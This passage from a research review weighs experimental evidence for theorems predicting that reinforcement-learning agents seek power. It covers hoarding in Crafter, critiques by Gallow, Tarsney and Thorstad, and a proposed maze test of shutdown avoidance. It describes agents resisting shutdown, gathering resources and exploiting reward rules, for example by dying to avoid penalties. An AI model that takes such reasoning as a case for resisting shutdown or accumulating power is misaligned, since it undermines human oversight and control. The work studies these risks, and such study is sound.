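Longer playthroughs may also raise the scores. Power, harm and violations are all totals, so a player who avoids an early ending meets more scenes and has more chances to add to each total. The ordinary agents exceeded the random player in every category that Mujtaba and colleagues list, from 30% more spying to 97% more trespassing. Longer play could explain this, but so could choosing more harmful actions in each scene. Dividing each total by the number of scenes would separate the two explanations.

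POWER measures what an agent could achieve from its current position, while the benchmark adds up the influence an agent exerts during a game. The two would differ even if the benchmark counted influence perfectly. For example, a character who burns the only bridge out of a city exerts a lot of physical force but may have fewer options afterwards. The benchmark's power and harm scores also partly measure the same actions, because harming someone changes their well-being, which the benchmark counts as one of four kinds of power.

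Shuffling the points among each game's achievements while keeping the stories the same would take the authors' preferences out of the result. The shuffles would form a small version of the orbit in the theorems. If agents trained on shuffled points still gained much more influence than the random player, scene for scene, the tendency could not come from what the authors chose to reward. Each agent takes several hours to train, so many research groups could run 20 shuffles of ten games. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

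### Hoarding in survival games

In a survival game, an agent can stockpile items it may need later, and researchers can count them. Several recent studies use Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. An agent gathers materials, makes tools and has to eat, drink and sleep to stay alive. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe or collecting a diamond. Its score also rises or falls by 0.1 for each unit of health it gains or loses. Making a second stone pickaxe earns no points, and the extra pickaxe has no use.

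Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained a PPO agent in Crafter for 10 billion steps and examined its critic. They swapped only the inventories between an early and a late observation from the same episode. In 89.1% of 10,000 such pairs, the late inventory, usually the fuller one, lowered the predicted reward in both observations. The critic had learned to associate a full inventory with having already completed most achievements.

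The critic did value an item when it had a use. An agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, and in 95.6% of the states tested, the critic gave a higher value to having both the pickaxe and a diamond in view than to having only one or neither. By contrast, the key-collecting agents appeared to value keys they didn't need. However, the test measured the critic's predictions, not how many items the agent picked up, and in CoinRun the critic and the policy disagreed.

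In 69.0% of 10,000 episodes, the same agent killed itself by walking into lava. This ended the episode without a penalty, whereas starving would first have lost it 0.1 points for each unit of health. In 99.2% of these cases, its food, water or energy was at two or below, out of a maximum of nine. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, it did not do this and collected more diamonds.

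Each result comes from a single training run, but the explanation is simple. Survival was useful to the agent only for earning reward. Once it has completed most of the achievements, it can expect little except losses from staying alive, while death is worth zero.

*CrafterDojo* allows a more direct check on hoarding because it compares three rewards in the same game. *CrafterDojo* (2025) describes one agent trained on the standard reward and another that also lost 10 points for dying. A third had the same death penalty but earned an extra 0.1 for every item it gained. The researchers then trained a separate network to imitate each agent and counted how often the network made a tool again after making it once:

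| Reward of the agent imitated | Average episode length | Repeat tools per episode | Repeat tools per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 324 steps | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Standard, with a death penalty | 7,191 steps | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| The same, with a bonus for items | 5,398 steps | 39.5 | 7.3 |

An agent with a reason to stay alive made 38 times as many unnecessary tools, mostly because its episodes were longer. A rate of one repeat tool in about 950 steps may reflect only occasional mistakes. The large increase came when the researchers rewarded the agent for items. Their bonus counted each new tool as a gain but did not subtract the materials used to make it, so the agent earned more reward by making the same tool again.

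These figures are good evidence that hoarding followed the reward, but they describe networks that imitated the agents, perhaps imperfectly. They also cover only tools, not stone, which an agent that wanted to survive might sensibly stockpile to build shelters.

Results for food and water were similar in a different survival game. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for keeping their health, food, water and energy above half full, with no extra reward for higher levels. The trained agents kept these levels in balance and ate about once every 95 steps. But each level has a maximum, so the agents had little opportunity to hoard.

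Agents gather resources when they are rewarded for being able to do many things. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents in Crafter to maximise an estimate of their potential empowerment, without any reward from the game. The agents collected wood and saplings, made tools, fought off enemies and sometimes built shelters. They completed seven or eight achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without the game's reward. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft anything complicated.

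This supports the idea that resources give an agent more influence over its future, but the researchers measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, to stop it from seeking control over things like its own hunger. The agent's goal was therefore to be able to change what it was carrying, and gathering materials is an obvious way to do that. An agent with empowerment measured over its position on the map might not have gathered the wood.

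None of these Crafter agents competed with other agents. In *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), several agents share one world and each earns its own reward. After a billion steps of training, agents collected food, water and stone less often when there were more of them, which the researchers attribute partly to competition. This doesn't show whether some agents took more than they needed and left less for the rest, because a shared supply would also run out sooner if every agent took only what it could use.

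## What these experimental designs cannot show

Researchers could improve many of these experiments by training on more reward functions, but some problems would remain because they affect gridworlds, Atari games and survival games alike.

### Whether to vary the reward or the learned goal

The theorems are about how many reward functions favor power-seeking, so experimenters can sample reward functions and train an agent on each. But a sample of 200 reward functions may not produce 200 different goals, because a trained network doesn't necessarily pursue its reward, as the CoinRun agents that ignored the coin showed. Some of the networks may have no goal at all.

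Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes external optimisation (what an agent earns reward for in training) from internal optimisation (what the network learns to aim for, if anything). Thorstad also describes a "wise fool" problem, in which theorists assume an agent is clever enough to overpower humanity but model it with methods too simple to describe human thought.

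Turner now accepts much of this criticism. He still thinks the theorems are informative about an agent that plans with its own internal goals, but not about optimal policies for the training reward. He had earlier argued against a critic who said the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and so a poor guide to real agents. The critic expected a capable planner with no goals of its own to develop instrumental goals if trained on a random reward. A new network trained on the same reward would probably settle into a simple habit.

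Turner's original reply was that behaviour at the optimum is easier to study and can at least rule things out. We can be confident that a chess champion won't let a beginner win in two moves, even if we can't predict the champion's opening. Similarly, if most goals are clearly easier to achieve by staying in operation, a capable agent should notice this even if it is far from optimal. This reply is convincing when the better policy is easy to find, as on the fork, but much weaker when that policy depends on a strategy no realistic agent would discover.

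Experimenters should vary the reward to test whether the theorems' predictions hold for trained agents. They should also keep the reward fixed and compare the goals that different agents learn, to test Krakovna and Kramar's prediction, which depends on the disputed assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. They could test the critic's claim by training some agents from scratch and others from a network that can already plan routes.

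### More choices do not always mean survival

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. Every possible future has the same expected value to this agent, and its desire for one future is independent of its desire for another. Gallow proves that, given any two complete plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

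This is consistent with the power-seeking theorems. On the fork, an agent is as likely to prefer "go left" to "go right, then to A" as the reverse. But going right is the best first move for 75% of reward functions, because three of the four plans begin with it. A reader commenting on a draft of Gallow's paper makes the same point about plans that begin by improving technology.

Gallow finds a similar bias in a game that offers the agent a different prize each day and ends when the agent takes one. With four prizes, the agent waits on the first day 75% of the time, because the best prize is usually still to come.

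Gallow argues that a bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option at once.

Suppose we add a similar risk to the fork, so that going left is safe but going right has a one-in-six chance of killing the agent before it can choose between A, B and C. If death has its own random reward, as in the theorems, a far-sighted agent does best to go right for about 71% of reward functions. Researchers need to record both survival and the number of options, because an experimenter who measured only survival would call these agents reckless, and one who counted only options would call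 them power-seeking.

Gallow also finds a bias towards actions with predictable results, which could distort an experiment if one branch is more random than the other. For example, suppose A, B and C each become a coin toss between two new endings, and all rewards come from the same bell curve. The share of reward functions that favour going right then falls from 75% to 70%, although the agent has just as many choices.

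These designs cannot show how strongly an agent would pursue its options. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help with many goals, but most people don't try to become one because of the time it takes and the risk of failure. *The Veto Variable* relies on the theory of instrumental convergence but concedes that the size of the bias is an open question.

An experiment could measure this by attaching a drawback to options, such as a risk of death. On the fork with a risk of death p, the predicted share of agents that go right is 3/4 − p/4. Training agents at several levels of risk would show whether they respond to it as optimal agents would. Answering Gallow's broader question about what desires future AI systems will have requires evidence from those systems.

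### Which goals to sample

As an earlier calculation showed, lowering the reward for every state except shutdown can remove the preference at the fork for the side with more options, but that change treats shutdown differently from the other states. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* shows that the distribution of goals can matter even when it treats every outcome alike.

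Tarsney proves this with a choice between two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, the agent can either:

- remove one outcome and get one of the other three at random; or
- boost one outcome, so that it happens half the time and the others happen one-sixth of the time each.

An agent that dislikes only one outcome should remove that outcome, because the agent is then certain to get something it likes. Boosting a good outcome would leave a one-in-six chance of the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome should boost it, because this gives a 50% chance of getting it, compared with 33% from removing one of the others.

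Removing an outcome is better if the gap in value between the two worst outcomes is larger than the gap between the two best, and how often this happens depends on the distribution of rewards. With uniform random rewards, it happens half the time. With an exponential distribution, where most rewards are small and a few are large, it happens a quarter of the time. If we reverse that distribution, so that most rewards are high and a few are very low, it happens three-quarters of the time. We therefore cannot say which option gives more power, meaning that it is more useful for most goals, without knowing something about the goals.

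The best reply is that many choices are easier to rank. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the option that offers more, under any distribution that meets Tarsney's conditions. The 75% figure for the fork also holds for any distribution that treats the four endings alike, as long as there are no ties and the agent is far-sighted.

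Another exception Tarsney identifies is the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, which is attractive for almost any goal. A lone agent in Harris's maze already has this kind of power over where it ends up, since it can reach every cell. Most people and organisations lack such power because others limit what they can do. Results from single-agent mazes may therefore be a poor guide to how agents behave when power is risky and incomplete.

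Most experimenters who sample rewards draw them independently, but a reader of Gallow's draft objects that an agent should value similar worlds similarly. Suppose the rewards for A, B and C on the fork have a correlation of 0.5 with one another and none with the reward for shutdown. If the rewards come from a bell curve, the share of samples that favour going right falls from 75% to 67%. If A, B and C always have the same reward, it falls to 50%, because the three endings are then effectively one.

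The same reader argues that the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that training produces. Researchers can compute how the predictions change under different distributions, but they need experiments with trained agents to find out which distribution is realistic.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking resources

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), Thorstad argues that avoiding shutdown is not evidence of accumulating resources. Although an agent that already wants to take control of the world has a reason to resist shutdown, other agents may resist it without wanting to take anything from anyone.

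Thorstad considers two ways to connect keeping options open with seeking power. First, an agent may need resources to keep its options open. But disempowering people could also close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with, and an agent could value options without valuing them enough to disempower people. Second, agents may seek power in the theorems' sense, meaning a good position from which to achieve their goals. But an agent trying to save the whales can seek this kind of power too, so seeking it need not involve disempowering people.

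Turner and colleagues presented the link between keeping options open and taking resources as a conjecture. The best argument for it is that if resources are limited and make more outcomes reachable, the counting argument for keeping options open should also apply to taking resources. However, the argument depends on when the agent knows what it needs.

Suppose two agents share three keys, each to a different room, and one agent can take its keys first. If this agent already knows which room it wants and each key takes time to collect, it should take one key. If it will learn which room is best only after the keys are gone, it may do better to take all three, because a single key would have only a one-in-three chance of opening the best room. The agents in the theorems know their reward functions from the start, so they don't have this reason to take spare keys.

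An experimenter could train agents in both versions and count the keys they take. The experimenter would need to measure the second agent's losses separately, because one agent can sometimes gain power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping that one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the order without taking power from the others. Experiments like this could show whether agents hoard in small environments, but not whether an advanced AI would disempower humanity.

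Thorstad also uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion about shutdown. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems predict that agents will usually enter it. If we reject this prediction because the states in Dreamland are all much the same, we should also be wary of counting states in other environments.

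Most plausibly, states should count separately only if the agent's goal distinguishes between them. On the fork, replacing shutdown with three rooms that have independent random rewards reduces the share favouring right from 75% to 50%. If the three rooms always share one reward, the share stays at 75%. An experiment can test whether trained agents respond the same way.

### Weak agents and convenient environments

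A trained agent may fail to choose the side with more options because it never finds them. Suppose an agent always finds shutdown but has only a 50% chance of finding each of A, B and C, and then chooses the best ending it has found. It will choose the side with more options for only 53% of reward functions, which is hard to distinguish from having no preference. If the chance of finding each of the three is 90%, the figure is 72%.

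Experimenters can reduce this problem by starting some training episodes near each ending. They should also record which endings each agent has visited and compare its choices with the optimal choices given those endings.

A high score can mislead too, because an agent that picks one of the four endings at random also goes right 75% of the time. As in the Pac-Man example, experimenters can detect this only by changing the rewards.

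The choice of environment is another source of bias. Researchers usually study a fork, an off-switch or a locked room because it contains the structure they are interested in. Such environments are reasonable for testing whether a mechanism works, but they provide little evidence of how often it would matter elsewhere.

A random sample of environments would help, but there is no neutral way to draw one. Gallow spreads probabilities over an agent's desires but knows of no natural way to do the same for the decisions it might face. In practice, experimenters could use a large set of levels that someone else designed for another purpose. They should publish their method for counting options before training any agents, and report every level, including those where neither side has more options.

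### A test that could fail

A better test could turn the fork into a maze that an agent must learn to navigate. Two one-way doors lead out of the starting room. The first has a shutdown sign and leads to one closed room, and the second leads to a hall with three closed rooms. An agent that enters a closed room stays there until the episode ends.

All four closed rooms should be equally far from the start. The agent receives no reward on the way, then a fixed reward for every step it spends in a room, including the shutdown room. The experimenter draws each room's reward independently from between 0 and 1. Every episode lasts the same number of steps, so the result cannot depend on a built-in penalty for shutdown or an early ending. Under these rules, the door to the three rooms is the better choice for 75% of reward functions at any discount factor above zero.

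A program should generate new walls for each episode and swap the doors in half of the episodes. Otherwise an agent could memorise a route or always turn the same way. The experimenter trains 200 agents, each on its own fixed set of four rewards, and records which door each one usually takes in new mazes. If the true share of agents that usually take a given door is 75%, the 95% interval is about ±6 percentage points. Testing the same agents for more episodes would not reduce this uncertainty, because it depends on the number of reward functions.

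The experiment needs two comparisons. Testing untrained networks would show whether the maze itself makes one door easier to reach. Training another 200 agents in mazes with three rooms behind each door would show whether the number of rooms matters. The shutdown sign should stay on the first door, which makes this a small version of Dreamland. If the theory is right, about 50% of these agents should choose the other door, and the difference between the two layouts should be 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±9 points.

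A third group of 200 agents would test whether choices follow the reward. For each original set of rewards, the experimenter swaps the shutdown room's reward with the highest reward among the other three rooms, then trains a new agent. This always moves the best reward to the other side, so an agent that learned to go to the best room should choose the opposite door from its predecessor. The results would distinguish several kinds of behaviour:

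| What the agents do | Choose the unmarked door (one room against three) | Choose the unmarked door (three against three) | Change doors after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the best room | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Pick a room at random | 75% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Pick a door at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always avoid the shutdown sign | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Real agents probably wouldn't reach 100% in the last column, because some will have two rooms with almost equal rewards and may go to the wrong one.

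The experimenter should also test each agent in an open space with all four rooms in view and equally close. An agent that goes to its best room there but takes the wrong door in the maze has learned what to aim for but not how to get there. An agent that goes to the wrong room in both places may have learned a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach.

The prediction would fail if the agents could reliably reach all the rooms but chose the unmarked door about equally often in both layouts. A 60% result in the main layout would suggest that options influence trained agents, but less than they influence optimal ones. A result close to 75%, with nearly all agents changing doors after the swap, would be good evidence that the prediction holds for trained agents in this maze. That result would not be very surprising, because the 75% follows from arithmetic once every agent can find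 its best room.

Thorstad objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, although we want to know how agents will behave given the choices designers make. We could learn more by repeating the test with rewards that designers would actually write.

To test this, researchers could give the rooms ordinary functions, such as charging, storage and repairs, and ask 50 engineers to write reward functions for realistic jobs. The engineers should not know that the experiment is about shutdown. Some would probably include a small penalty for every step of operation, which could make shutdown more attractive, while others might reward only completed work. The theorems don't predict what percentage of these agents would avoid shutdown. If these agents avoided it much less often than the agents with random rewards, the result would support Thorstad's objection, at least for simple jobs.

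The three groups of 200 would require 600 trained agents. If each needed about three hours on one graphics processor, as in Procgen's easier setting, the total would be about 1,800 hours. Many research groups could afford this, although the engineers' reward functions would add to the cost.

### The studies compared

Most of the trained agents in these studies had one or a few hand-written reward functions. The calculations used many random reward functions but involved no training. Thornley and colleagues' experiments with random coin values and the Atari experiments with random rewards did not test a choice between more and fewer options.

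| Study | Computed or trained | Reward functions | Measure of power | Control or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, one agent | Computed | Many, drawn at random | POWER of each cell | Different discount factors |
| Harris and Suo, two agents | Computed | Many random pairs | Correlation between the agents' POWERs | Identical rewards; a rule against sharing cells |
| Leike and colleagues | Trained | One | Use of a button that disables interruption | A different algorithm |
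| Thornley and colleagues | Trained | One for each of nine grids, plus random coin values | Choice of the longer episode | A reward that favours neither length |
| Cullen and colleagues | Trained | An ordinary and an alternative reward, on many grids | How evenly agents choose between lengths | The alternative reward |
| Yang and colleagues | Trained assistant | Two aims | A bystander's loss of influence | An assistant that acts at random |
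| Turner and Tadepalli, *Montezuma's Revenge* | Neither (proof) | All rearrangements | Leaving the first room | None |
| Burda and colleagues, curiosity | Trained | Curiosity reward only | Game score; length of *Pong* rallies | An agent that acts at random |
| Mahankali and colleagues | Trained | Random rewards, mostly added to game scores | Game score; area explored | Agents without the random rewards |
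| Koch and colleagues, keys | Trained | One | Collection of unneeded keys | Levels like those in training |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, keys | Trained | One | Reward lost by overvaluing keys | Agents trained only on key-rich levels |
| Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli | Trained | One for each of four tasks | Damage to green cells | Agents without the penalty |
| Baker and colleagues | Trained | Two opposed rewards, plus food variants | Control of boxes and ramps | No arena without opponents |
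| Mujtaba and colleagues | Trained | One for each of ten games | Labelled acts of influence | A random player; an artificial conscience |
| Naderi and colleagues | Trained | Two | Predicted value of items | A penalty for dying |
| *CrafterDojo* | Networks that imitated trained agents | Three | Repeated tools | Different rewards |
| Ji and colleagues, Crafter | Trained | Empowerment only | Achievements completed | Other exploration methods; a survival reward |
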